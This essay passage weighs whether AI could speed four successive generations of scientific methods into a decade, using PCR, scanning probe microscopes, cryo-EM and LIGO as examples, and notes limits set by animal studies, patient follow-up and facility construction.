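Four dependent generations in ten years look most plausible for *bench methods*, such as PCR, which need little more than chemicals and standard equipment. Much of the two years PCR took went on getting the reaction to work. AI could suggest better conditions, and a robot could test hundreds of them side by side. The living material being studied often limits how fast the work can go. If each of the four generations needs a six-month study in mice, those studies take up two years of the decade. If each generation also has to follow patients for five years, the follow-up alone takes twenty years.

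Development times vary more for laboratory machines. The scanning tunnelling microscope took about four years, and the atomic force microscope, which extended the method to insulating surfaces, followed about four years later. That makes two generations in about eight years without AI, with the second building on the first. Fitting four such generations into ten years would require work to go only 1.6 times faster. But this kind of estimate can be far too optimistic, since cryo-EM took almost three decades to get a good enough detector.

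The serial objection is hardest to answer for large facilities. LIGO's first detectors took 6.3 years to construct and install and another 4.4 to commission, more than a decade in total, not counting design, approval or the search itself. If robots made construction four times faster, the two stages would still take six years. Halving the commissioning time as well would cut the total to 3.8 years, short enough for two generations in a decade but not four.

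Amodei writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He adds that even superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
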